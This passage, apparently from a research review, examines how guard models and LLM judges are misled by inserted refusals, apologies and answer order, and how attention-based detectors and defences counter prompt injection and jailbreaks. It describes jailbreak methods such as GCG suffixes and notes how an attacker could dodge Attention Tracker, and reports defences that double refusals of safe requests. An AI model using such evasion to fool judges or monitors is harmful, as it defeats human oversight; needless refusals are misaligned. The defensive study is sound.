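They repaired the seven guards outside the Aegis2 group by removing between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. On WildGuardTest, the average DFR@3 for refusals at the start of answers fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The gates were trained only on refusals in that position, but the average also fell for refusals in the middle, to 2.28%, and at the end, to 2.82%. The same components therefore seem to be responsible for part of the shortcut wherever the refusal appears. On BeaverTails, which wasn't used to train the gates, the average fell from 17.00% to 4.00%. But these tests used the same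 three refusal sentences as the training, so they don't show how well the repair works on new wordings.

The usual summary of accuracy hardly changed. F1, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct, went from an average of 75.26% to 74.96% on WildGuardTest. But the F1 and catch rates together imply how many harmless answers each guard flagged, and these false alarms increased, in two cases by more than double:

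| Guard model | DFR@3 before → after | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.72% → 2.85% | 67% → 72% | 2.1% → 3.3% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.71% → 11.70% | 74% → 77% | 3.0% → 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 15.96% → 8.51% | 76% → 78% | 3.0% → 3.1% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 18.09% → 0.35% | 64% → 77% | 5.6% → 11.9% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 6.38% → 0.35% | 62% → 77% | 2.6% → 6.4% |
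| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 8.87% → 0.35% | 77% → 73% | 4.8% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 6.03% → 0.00% | 81% → 82% | 4.9% → 5.1% |

The repair seems to have made the two LlamaGuard3 models more likely to flag any answer, which by itself would reduce the number of flips. Qwen3Guard-8B gives clearer evidence for the repair, because its failures disappeared while its other error rates stayed almost the same.

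The choice of components also matters. When the researchers removed only attention heads from WildGuard-7B, its failure rate was still 16.01%. Removing only neurons brought the failure rate to zero, but the guard then caught just 30.14% of harmful answers. The combined repair removed 0.5% of the heads and 8.6% of the neurons.

A guard should still be able to recognise real refusals. The five guards that report refusals as a separate label could still do so after losing much of their tendency to treat a refusal as proof of harmlessness. The share of real refusals they recognised fell only from 98.88% to 96.89%. The inserted sentences had also made these guards mislabel compliant answers as refusals, and the rate of that error fell from 25.27% to 7.66%.

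Results from the unrepaired guards had already suggested that judging harm and detecting refusals are partly separate functions. When a refusal flipped Qwen3Guard-8B's verdict on harm, the guard also relabelled the answer as a refusal only 18.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for WildGuard-7B.

The intervention is better evidence than the comparison between families because each guard serves as its own control. It supports the claim that particular components help turn refusal language into a "harmless" verdict. It can't show that those components acquired this role from the imbalance in the training data, though that remains plausible.

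### Apologies and answer order in LLM judges

An LLM judge that compares two answers can have a similar weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges, all now old models, from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts and asked each judge which answer in each pair was safer or whether the two were tied.

They examined five surface features, which they call artifacts. Three were added to an answer: an apology at the start, a false authoritative source, and a friendly offer of more help at the end. For the fourth, verbosity, a language model made the answer longer while keeping its meaning. For the fifth, position, they swapped the order of the answers without changing the text.

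The first test pairs an answer with a copy that has the artifact added. The correct verdict is a tie, and the score is the share of comparisons that the altered copy wins minus the share it loses. The second test uses answers from two models. The researchers add the artifact to every answer from one model and measure how much that model's win rate changes.

| Judge | Apology, copies of one answer | Apology, change in win rate | Order, change in win rate |
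|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

Positive numbers show a preference for the apology in the apology columns and for the answer that comes first in the last column. Nine of the 11 judges changed a model's win rate by more than two points in response to an apology, and only Command R among them marked apologetic answers down.

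When GPT-4 Turbo compared two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added, it almost always chose the apologetic copy. When the answers differed, apologies changed the win rate by only 15 points. A small bias toward apologies could produce both results. Suppose a judge gives each answer a safety score and adds a small bonus, b, for an apology. Two copies of one answer have equal scores, so the apologetic copy wins even if b is tiny, unless the judge declares a tie. Different answers usually have different scores, so the bonus changes the winner only when the apologetic answer was behind by less than b.

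For example, if score differences are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a bonus of 0.3 changes the winner in 15% of pairs. A bonus of 0.01 changes the winner in only 0.5% of pairs but could still decide every comparison between copies. The first test therefore detects whether a judge has a preference at all, and the second better indicates how much the preference matters in practice.

The order of the answers has the opposite pattern. Most judges recognised two identical answers as a tie whichever came first, although Llama 3 8B and Command R often didn't. When the answers differed, order changed win rates by up to 29 points, about twice the largest effect of an apology. Order is easier to deal with than an apology, which stays in the text when the answers are swapped. A researcher can run each comparison in both orders and average the results, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did when they tested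 the other artifacts.

The other artifacts mattered less. Longer wording and the offer of help each changed win rates by at most two points, while false sources lowered them by up to eight. Earlier studies found that judges favour long answers, but the longer answers in those studies could also contain more information.

Agreement with human raters ranged from 62% to 71% across the judges and did not predict robustness. Command R Plus agreed with the raters only 62% of the time, but apologies had almost no effect on its choices, while GPT-4o mini agreed 69% of the time and strongly favoured the apologetic copy. A judge can match human labels for the wrong reason if most of the safe answers in the test contain apologies.

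Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that judges might do better if they reasoned step by step, but they didn't test this. The results for GuardReasoner are discouraging, since refusals misled both versions even though they reason before giving a verdict.

### Newer judges

Tests on newer models suggest that position bias has shrunk in many judges but hasn't gone away. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges of general answer quality. They measured position bias as how far the first answer's share of wins was from 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of only 0.004, but GPT-5.4 had 0.083, more than the 0.045 of the much older GPT-4o. Verbosity had almost no effect on any judge.

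The same judge can be modestly biased on one task and heavily biased on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of 0.041 in that study. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of articles, Haiku's choice depended on the order in 908 comparisons. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) found the opposite effect for mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second.

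A judge with a small average bias can also change many verdicts when the order of the answers is reversed, because errors in favour of the first answer cancel out errors in favour of the second. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 0.020 in MiniMax-M2.7, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which used a different dataset, found that reversing the order changed 14.7% of the model's verdicts. None of these four studies concerned safety, so they are better evidence of order effects in general than of order effects in verdicts on harm.

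Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran the closest retest for safety in *Style Over Substance*. They gave eight judges one answer at a time and asked whether it was unsafe. They added short passages to 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals without changing the original text. They also showed most of the judges the same unaltered answer three times to measure how often a verdict changes by chance.

Putting a refusal in front of a harmful answer and adding a hypothetical framing flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts. Its verdicts on unaltered answers varied only 0.5% of the time. The same changes flipped 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 8.3% of the verdicts from Llama Guard 4, a newer relative of the LlamaGuard3 models. Claiming that the material was for a course flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts but only 1.0% of GPT-4o mini's. Another guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b,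 changed at most 1.2% of its verdicts under any addition, which is within its normal variation.

Some signs of safety had the reverse effect. A moralising remark at the end led Llama Guard 4 to catch 16 harmful answers it had previously missed, and to miss none it had caught. The type of harm also mattered. The most effective additions flipped none of GPT-4o mini's or Llama Guard 4's verdicts on malware and hacking, perhaps because a sentence of framing blends in with prose but not with code. But there were few malware examples, only 17 for GPT-4o mini.

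Changing the grading prompt cut GPT-4o mini's flip rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt already told the model to judge content over tone and warned that an answer can refuse first and then supply harmful detail. The new, shorter prompt told it to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to grade only whether specific, actionable harmful content was present. The model and the answers were the same, so the improvement must come from the prompt, though it isn't clear which part of the new wording was responsible.

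The judges that Alloula and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were largely unaffected by irrelevant context, which consisted of explanations of unrelated terms. Such explanations have no particular association with safe answers, so this result resembles the refusal study's result for control sentences more than its result for apologies.

Zhou and colleagues used only small and mid-tier general models as judges, on answers from models that are now old. None of these studies repeats the paired apology test on current frontier models, so it is unclear whether those models would favour an apologetic copy of the same answer.

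### What a jury of judges can fix

Since judges have different biases, one possible remedy is a jury, in which several models judge the same answers and the majority decides. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three juries. One used the larger model from each family, one used the smaller models, and the third used three models selected for robustness, agreement with people and opposing biases: Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Claude tended to favour the second answer and Llama the first, so their preferences could partly cancel out.

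The selected jury was the most robust of the three and greatly reduced the effects seen in individual judges. It agreed with people 70% of the time, about as often as the best single judge. But apologies and answer order still affected its verdicts. Apologies probably did so because Claude and Llama both favoured the apologetic copy and Command R Plus was neutral, so no juror offset the bias.

A majority vote works best when judges make their mistakes independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far this was from true for a panel of nine, on a task unrelated to safety. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors and k is the number of judges, the panel is worth about

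n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, although fewer than one item in the whole test should have had that result if their errors had been independent.

Asking the same judge several times helps even less when the mistake is systematic. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade each answer with the added refusal three times and took the majority verdict, which lowered the flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Picking models from different companies is not enough either, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make their errors independent. Anyone assembling a jury therefore has to measure which mistakes its members share, including how an apology affects each one's verdicts.

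## Reading and correcting attention inside the model

Feng and colleagues weakened the refusal shortcut by permanently removing the attention heads and neurons that carried it. Other researchers keep every component and use the attention weights while the model runs. Some read the weights to detect attempts to mislead the model, and others change them so that the model attends more to the harmful part of a text. These methods were tested on models that answer requests or carry out tasks, not on safety judges, but they could also apply to guard models and LLM judges, which compute attention in the same way.

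### Detecting an injected instruction

Prompt injection threatens LLM judges and any other application that gives a language model a trusted instruction and outside data. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of it in the model's attention. The model produces its answer from the last token of the input, which normally gives much of its attention to the trusted instruction. When the data contain an injected instruction, some attention heads shift attention from the trusted instruction to the injected one, which the paper calls the distraction effect.

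Their detector, also called Attention Tracker, works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 30 random sentences. The researchers copy each one and add a simple injected instruction to the copy.
2. The model reads each sentence after a trusted instruction. For every head, the researchers add up the attention weights from the last token to the tokens of the trusted instruction.
3. They keep the heads whose totals clearly differ between the clean sentences and the copies.
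4. For a new input, they average the totals of these heads, which gives the focus score.
5. They flag the input if its focus score is below a threshold.

A head passes step 3 if

(μ_N − kσ_N) − (μ_A + kσ_A) > 0

μ_N and σ_N are the mean and standard deviation of the head's totals on the clean sentences, μ_A and σ_A are the corresponding values for the copies, and a larger k makes the selection stricter. Suppose k is 4 and a head averages 0.60 on clean sentences and 0.30 on the copies. If both standard deviations are 0.03, the result is 0.48 − 0.42 = 0.06 and the head passes. If both are 0.05, the result is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 and the head fails, because its totals vary too much to be reliable.

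With k at 4, the rule keeps about three of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B, or about 0.3%. Hung and colleagues tested such choices using AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On a public dataset from the company deepset, Attention Tracker scored 0.82 with all of Llama 3's heads and 0.99 with the selected ones. A stricter rule that left about one head lowered the score to 0.87.

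Across five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker scored 0.97 to 1.00 on two public datasets. Two detectors trained on known injections were less consistent. Protect AI's scored 0.69 on the first dataset and 0.90 on the second, while Meta's Prompt-Guard scored 0.97 and 0.75. Asking each model directly whether the data were safe gave scores from 0.49 to 0.92. Attention Tracker also needs no extra run of the model, since the model computes its attention weights anyway. But it requires access to those attention weights, which outside users of a closed model don't have.

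Hung and colleagues also found that the same heads in Qwen2 reacted to injections in three different datasets, so selecting heads once, on the synthetic sentences, seemed to be enough. When they lengthened the data after a fixed instruction, the focus score barely fell.

### Attention Tracker on agents' inputs

In October 2026, Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested those conclusions on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or banking software. An attacker can place an instruction in a tool's output, which the agent then reads along with the user's task. They used the same five models and corrected an error in the original code that had misplaced the boundary between instruction and data. They also measured focus as the code does, which differs from the formula in the original paper:

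focus = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

A(I) is the last token's attention to the instruction and A(D) is its attention to the data.

The table gives the average AUROC over the five models and includes AttnDA, an alternative that Kawasaki and Lee propose. It also compares selecting or training on the synthetic sentences with doing so on separate examples from the same dataset.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset |
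|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (multi-step tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

The original result held up on short prompts. On AgentDojo, heads selected on synthetic sentences did little better than guessing on average, with results ranging from 0.39 for Qwen2 to 0.83 for Gemma 2. AgentDojo's inputs are much longer and contain structured records. In Llama 3, the focus scores of attacks and harmless inputs largely overlapped on AgentDojo, whereas harmless inputs scored clearly higher on the deepset data. So the finding that length hardly matters doesn't seem to hold for long tool outputs.

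The retest also casts doubt on whether one threshold can work everywhere, but only indirectly, because AUROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose harmless inputs have a focus score of 0.8 and attacks 0.5 in one setting, while the scores are 0.4 and 0.2 in another. The AUROC is 1 in both settings, but a threshold of 0.65, which separates the two groups in the first, would flag every harmless input in the second. So a high AUROC on several datasets doesn't show that one threshold would work for all of them. An AUROC near 0.5 on any dataset is evidence against a shared threshold, because the scores of attacks and harmless inputs overlap too much there for any threshold to separate them cleanly.

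AttnDA replaces the plain average with a learned classifier over all the heads. It gives each head the weight

w = (μ_A − μ_N) / (v_A + v_N)

where v_A and v_N are the variances of the head's focus on attacks and on harmless inputs. (The full formula also includes a small correction that keeps a tiny variance from producing a huge weight.) A head counts for more if its average focus differs greatly between the two groups and varies little within them. Attention Tracker in effect gives each head a weight of 1 or 0.

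AttnDA can also use heads that attend more to the trusted instruction during an attack, whereas Attention Tracker discards them. These heads hardly mattered on the deepset prompts and the LLMail-Inject emails. In AgentDojo, however, 41.7% of Qwen2's heads behaved this way and accounted for 27.1% of the classifier's squared weights. This helps explain why Attention Tracker did badly even when the researchers selected its heads using AgentDojo itself.

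The learned classifier needs examples from the setting where it will run. When Kawasaki and Lee trained on one dataset and tested on another, AttnDA averaged 0.79 and Attention Tracker 0.75. But AttnDA scored at most 0.65 on AgentDojo when trained on any other dataset. Different heads were useful on AgentDojo, and Qwen2's learned weights for it had almost no similarity to those for the other datasets. A version of the classifier that also modelled correlations between heads fitted AgentDojo well but fell to 0.51 on LLMail-Inject and 0.41 on InjecAgent.

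Kawasaki and Lee also trained a classifier on hidden states, the internal vectors that activation probes read. It scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on the dataset it was trained on, but averaged only 0.58 on the others. They suspect that hidden states contain more detail about particular words, which makes it easier for a classifier to learn features specific to one dataset. The classifier also has more numbers to fit, since it reads thousands of dimensions rather than a few hundred attention heads.

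The AgentDojo results come from just 51 samples, so their exact values are uncertain. The 95% interval for AttnDA's score of 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00, well above Attention Tracker's 0.62. For classifiers trained on AgentDojo and tested on the other datasets, the intervals include Attention Tracker's averages, so AttnDA's advantage there is much less certain.

Reading attention also takes extra memory, which the original claim of free detection leaves out. The usual fast implementations of attention don't keep the full table of weights. Storing it raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for an input of 2,048 tokens, while the hidden-state classifier needed 2.2 gigabytes. Detection uses only the last token's row, so a better implementation could avoid most of this increase.

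### Detecting the presence or the effect of an attack

An injected instruction can be present without affecting the model, so the other October 2026 retest, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* by Gupta and Tembey (2026), separated attacks that worked from those that failed. The researchers ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and compared them with 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format. A language model judged that the response followed the injected instruction in 800 of the attacks on Qwen and 569 of those on Gemma.

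They adapted five methods to this setup. Apart from Attention Tracker, these were:

- PIShield, a probe on the last token's hidden state that learns to tell inputs with injections from clean ones
- J-lens, which translates hidden states into words the model might be about to use and here served to find concepts related to attacks
- a "role confusion" probe, which measures how far the model represents outside text as if it came from a more trusted source
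- an exposure probe, which predicts from hidden states whether an agent has just read an injection

| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
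| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best detector of successful attacks on both models, and PIShield was the best detector of failed ones. Gupta and Tembey argue that a model has to draw information from an injected instruction to follow it, and does so partly through attention. PIShield only has to detect that an injection is present. A blatant injection may be easy for both PIShield to detect and the model to reject.

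A single overall score does not show this difference. Attention Tracker's overall AUROC on Qwen was 0.794 because 60% of the attacks had failed. It would have been about 0.70 if only 5% had succeeded, and 0.949 if all had. The choice of detector should depend on what the operator wants to catch. Someone who runs an LLM judge mainly needs to know when an injected instruction has changed a grade, so a signal tied to the effect suits them better. A presence detector would be more useful for finding users who attempt such attacks.

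*BASIS* (2026), cited by Gupta and Tembey, reports a similar result. A probe that detects whether an injection is present reached an AUROC of 1.000, but its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on attack success reached 0.953.

The retests disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers. Kawasaki and Lee counted every injected input as an attack, whether or not it worked, so failed attacks may have lowered Attention Tracker's scores. Gupta and Tembey clearly marked the boundary between the task and the outside content in every prompt, which real agent sessions may not do. They point out that successful and failed attacks could differ in wording, length or type, and that their adaptations of the methods may have changed what each one measures. They set no thresholds, so they don't show how many harmless texts an operator would have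 to flag to catch most of the successful attacks.

### Attention slipping

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. In many jailbreaks, the request remains as it was and the attacker changes the text around it. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured what happens to the model's attention to the request as the surrounding text becomes more effective. For each head, they added up the attention from the last token to the harmful request and calculated

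attention ratio = (attention to the request inside the jailbreak) / (attention to the request on its own)

The researchers began with an automated attack called GCG, which adds a suffix to the request and repeatedly revises the suffix to make the model comply. They ran it on 100 harmful requests and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the median attention ratio fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 during the attack. It also fell in the other three models, and they call this decline "attention slipping".

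The early drop from 1 to 0.8 is roughly what we would expect from adding any text, because attention weights must sum to one. The suffix was 60 tokens long throughout, so the further drop to 0.3 must come from its content.

Two other attacks don't have such a clear sequence of steps. One rewrites the whole prompt around the request, and the other puts examples of a compliant chatbot in front of it. To study them, Hu and colleagues took finished jailbreaks and replaced 12.5%, 25%, 50% or all of the text around the request with a meaningless placeholder. The more of the original text remained, the more often the jailbreak worked and the less attention the request received.

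Token Highlighter, an existing defence, finds the tokens that contribute most to compliance and weakens their vectors. SmoothLLM, another existing defence, makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the answers. Stronger settings of both defences raised the attention ratio and lowered the success rate of the attacks.

All these results are correlations. GCG searches for text that makes the model comply, and that text may shift attention only as a side effect. Replacing part of a jailbreak or scrambling its letters changes everything the model computes from the text, not just attention. Finding out whether attention matters requires changing it directly while keeping the text the same.

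### Sharpening attention

Attention Sharpening, the defence that Hu and colleagues propose, does this with a temperature, T, which divides the attention scores before the softmax step. For token i with score s_i, the new weight is

W · exp(s_i / T) / Σ exp(s_j / T)

The sum runs over all tokens j in the prompt, and W is the total attention the prompt received before the change. Attention therefore moves only between prompt tokens. At T = 1, nothing changes. A lower T enlarges the differences between scores, so the highest-scoring tokens gain weight and the others lose it.

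Suppose one relevant token has a score of 3 and 50 irrelevant tokens have a score of 0. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, the relevant token gets 20.1 / 70.1, or about 29% of the weight. Sharpening with a temperature of 0.5 doubles its score to 6. Since e⁶ is about 403, its share rises to 403 / 453, or about 89%, which undoes almost all of the dilution in this example.

Lowering the temperature concentrates attention on the relevant token only if that token already has the highest score. If the attacker adds one distracting token with a score of 4, the harmful token starts with 16% of the weight and the distracting one with 44%. At a temperature of 0.5, the harmful token drops to 12% and the distracting one rises to 87%, because softmax computes the weights from the scores alone, regardless of which token is harmful.

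Hu and colleagues recognise both possibilities and argue that either can stop a jailbreak. If the attention goes to the harmful request, the model's safety training takes effect. If it goes to the surrounding text, the model may miss the request and fail to answer it usefully. The second outcome may be acceptable for a chatbot but not for a judge, because a judge that overlooks the harmful passage marks it as safe.

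To test the defence, they collected jailbreaks that had already worked on the undefended models. They measured usefulness by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an old OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, and they tuned the two rival defences to have similar attack success rates where possible. These are the averages over the four models:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Cost of running it |
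|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% | – |
| Attention Sharpening | 51% | 80.7% | None reported |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% | Gradient calculation and extra memory |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% | 20 runs per prompt |

On average, Attention Sharpening took little compute and halved the number of successful attacks, but Token Highlighter did slightly better on both measures. The results varied by model. On Llama 3.1 8B, 47% of attacks still worked with Attention Sharpening and 28% with Token Highlighter. On Qwen2.5 7B, 53% worked with Attention Sharpening and 64% with Token Highlighter, but Attention Sharpening lowered the win rate from 79.1% to 76.0%, while Token Highlighter didn't lower it.

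This experiment shows that changing attention can stop jailbreaks without any change to the text. It doesn't show that the defence works by restoring attention to the harmful request, because the researchers report success rates but not attention ratios for the sharpened models. The jailbreaks had worked on the unaltered models, and a prompt fitted closely to one model may fail after almost any change to that model. A useful control would change attention by the same amount without favouring the harmful request.

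### Reweighting selected heads

DETAM, a defence that Li, Jiang and Wei (2025) present in *DETAM*, changes attention only in certain heads and specifies which tokens should gain weight. To find the heads, the researchers divide each jailbreak into the user's actual request, P, and the attacker's added text, T. They then compute, for each head,

S = (A(P) − A(T)) / A(P)

where A(P) is the average attention per token of the request and A(T) is the average per token of the added text. Averaging per token prevents a long jailbreak from dominating just because it has more tokens. If a head gives 0.02 to each token of the request and 0.01 to each added token, S is 0.5. If the numbers are the other way round, S is −1.

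The researchers subtract the average S over successful jailbreaks from the average S over jailbreaks that the model resisted. In the example, the difference would be 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. The paper is inconsistent about which heads it then selects. The rule in its method section keeps heads with large negative differences, but in its later analysis the selected heads have large positive ones. The later version fits the defence's purpose, because heads with positive differences focus more on the request when the model resists.

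For each new prompt, DETAM first asks the model to state the user's core intention, which locates the request's tokens. It then multiplies the attention weights on those tokens by 5 in the selected heads and renormalises them. A request that had 10% of a head's attention would end up with 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. This calculation follows the paper's description. The printed equation instead multiplies the attention mask, which is normally 0 for visible tokens, so it would have no effect if taken literally. DETAM changes the weights only while the model produces the first few tokens of its answer, since refusals usually begin there.

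Li and colleagues tested five kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful behaviours. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. DETAM lowered the average success rate from 46.0% to 1.2% on Llama 2 7B and from 81.8% to 4.0% on Vicuna 13B, a model without special safety training. On a stricter measure, with GPT-4o as the judge, the rates fell from 31.8% to 0.8% and from 61.6% to 2.2%. The table compares DETAM on Llama 2 with two of the strongest competing defences: SafeDecoding, which uses a second, safety-trained model to guide the choice of words, and PAT, which puts optimised text before the prompt.

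| Llama 2 7B | No defence | DETAM | SafeDecoding | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, five kinds | 46.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 16.6% |
| Successful attacks, varied real-world strategies | 18.5% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Safe requests refused, XSTest | 32.0% | 66.4% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Safe requests refused, ORBench-Hard | 92.3% | 85.7% | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Prompts with all instructions followed | 29.4% | 26.6% | 22.2% | 26.1% |

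DETAM had milder side effects than its rivals, but it more than doubled refusals on XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous. A judge with a comparable problem would have a much higher false positive rate on such texts. ORBench-Hard gave the opposite result, though Llama 2 already refused nearly everything in it. DETAM also helped less against the varied attacks than against the five standard kinds. On Vicuna, 26.5% of the varied attacks still worked, down from 76.5%.

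Another of Li and colleagues' experiments makes it less clear how much the choice of heads matters, because emphasising the request in randomly chosen heads also stopped most of the attacks. On Llama 3 8B, one strong attack succeeded 96% of the time without a defence, 22% of the time when DETAM used random heads, and 4% of the time when it used the heads it had found in Llama 2.

The defence depends on finding the request first. If that step misidentifies a disguised request, the reweighting emphasises the wrong words. Even when it succeeds, a safety judge might do as well by assessing only the request, without changing attention. Li and colleagues didn't compare DETAM with this simpler option. They estimate that finding the request by prompting the same model doubles the running time, although a small separate model could do it with less computation.

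### Defences that apply at every token

Some developers defend a model with written safety rules in the system prompt, the instructions it receives before the conversation. These rules resemble an LLM judge's rubric. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) compares them with constitutional adapters, which are small additions to the model itself.

To make an adapter, Lowet and Kurzeja had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents that illustrate the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. These were stories and conversations in which an AI behaves well in difficult situations, and they contained no jailbreaks. Claude wrote a similar number of control documents from a handbook on careful work that had no ethical content. The researchers trained one small set of changes on each collection and subtracted the control changes from the constitutional ones, to remove effects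 of style and format. In the version that alters the model's weights, an attention output matrix W becomes

W + α(ΔW_constitution − ΔW_control)

where α sets the strength. Another version leaves the weights alone and adds a learned vector to each token's hidden state. Both act on every token, however far it is from the start of the prompt.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B. With short prompts, safety rules in the system prompt worked about as well as the adapters against single-message jailbreaks. Lowet and Kurzeja then inserted passages from old books between the rules and the jailbreak. As the passages got longer, the rules became less effective, until the model with rules did worse than one with the same padding and no rules. The adapters remained effective at every length tested, as did a simpler method that adds a fixed "refusal" vector to each token.

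The researchers expected this because earlier work had found that attention to the system prompt fades in long conversations. They didn't measure attention themselves, so the experiment shows that the written rules lost their effect with distance but not why. The explanation also applies less directly to this model, because three in four of its attention layers use a different mechanism from the softmax attention described earlier. The padding test used only one family of jailbreaks.

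At normal strength, the adapters also raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and lowered scores on coding and tool use. An operator can reduce these side effects by lowering α, but this also weakens the protection. Adapters trained only on the control documents made the model easier to jailbreak, so training on well-written, harmless text isn't enough by itself.

The result is a reason to test whether a rubric at the start of a long transcript loses its effect on an LLM judge in the same way. It doesn't show that an adapter would make the judge's verdicts more accurate, since an adapter that makes a chatbot refuse more might just make a judge flag more.

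### Whether attention weights explain a decision

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers with a single attention layer. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, such as how much the output changed when a word was removed. Jain and Wallace also found that very different sets of weights could lead to almost the same prediction for the same text. They argued that if many attention patterns produce the same decision, the pattern a model shows can't be the reason for it.

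Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained model would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to use different attention, the alternative weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model. They concluded that whether attention explains a decision depends on what one means by an explanation. Attention may offer a plausible account of a decision even if other accounts are possible.

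Detection doesn't require settling this dispute. A focus score can be a good warning sign even if the shift in attention is only a side effect of the attack, as long as the two keep occurring together. The AgentDojo results show the risk of relying on this link, which weakened when the inputs changed. The claim that a judge passed a text because its attention shifted is stronger, and testing it requires an experiment that changes the attention and observes the verdict.

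Attention Sharpening and DETAM are experiments of that kind on chatbots, and they support the claim that attention affects whether a model refuses. Randomly chosen heads worked in DETAM, which makes it harder to attribute refusals to specific heads. The adapters are interventions too, but they change what passes through the model more generally, so their success provides little evidence about attention weights.

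### Small models and informed attackers

All six studies used open models, since researchers need access to the internals, and most of the models were small. Results against ready-made attacks may also overstate how well a defence works, because an attacker who knows about the defence can design prompts to get around it.

| Study | Models tested | What the attackers could adapt to |
|---|---|---|
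| Hung and colleagues | Five, 1.5 to 9 billion parameters | Nothing about the detector |
| Kawasaki and Lee | The same five | Nothing about the detector |
| Gupta and Tembey | Two, 26 and 35 billion parameters | The model's behaviour, but not the detector's scores |
| Hu and colleagues | Four, 7 to 9 billion parameters | The defended model, in one test |
| Li and colleagues | Four, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Nothing about the defence |
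| Lowet and Kurzeja | Four, up to 8 billion parameters | The defended model's replies |

Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with variants that changed the model's behaviour, but nobody looked for attacks that would keep the focus score high. Attention Tracker depends on just a few heads, so an attacker with the same open model could compute the score and look for wording that affects the answer without shifting those heads' attention much.

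In Lowet and Kurzeja's multi-turn tests, the attacker was another language model that changed its approach in response to the target model's replies but had no access to the target's internals. The adapters increased the share of attacks the target resisted by about 30 percentage points, while written rules helped much less.

Hu and colleagues ran the most demanding test, in which GCG optimised its suffix against models that already used Attention Sharpening. On average, the attack succeeded 42% of the time without the defence, 34% with it at a temperature of 0.4, and 23% at 0.2. The more vulnerable models benefited most. The success rate fell from 63% to 11% on Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 11% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B. The test covered one method of attack, which can only add a suffix, so it doesn't show how well the defence would work against someone who rewrites the whole prompt.

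## Finding a short harmful passage in a long text

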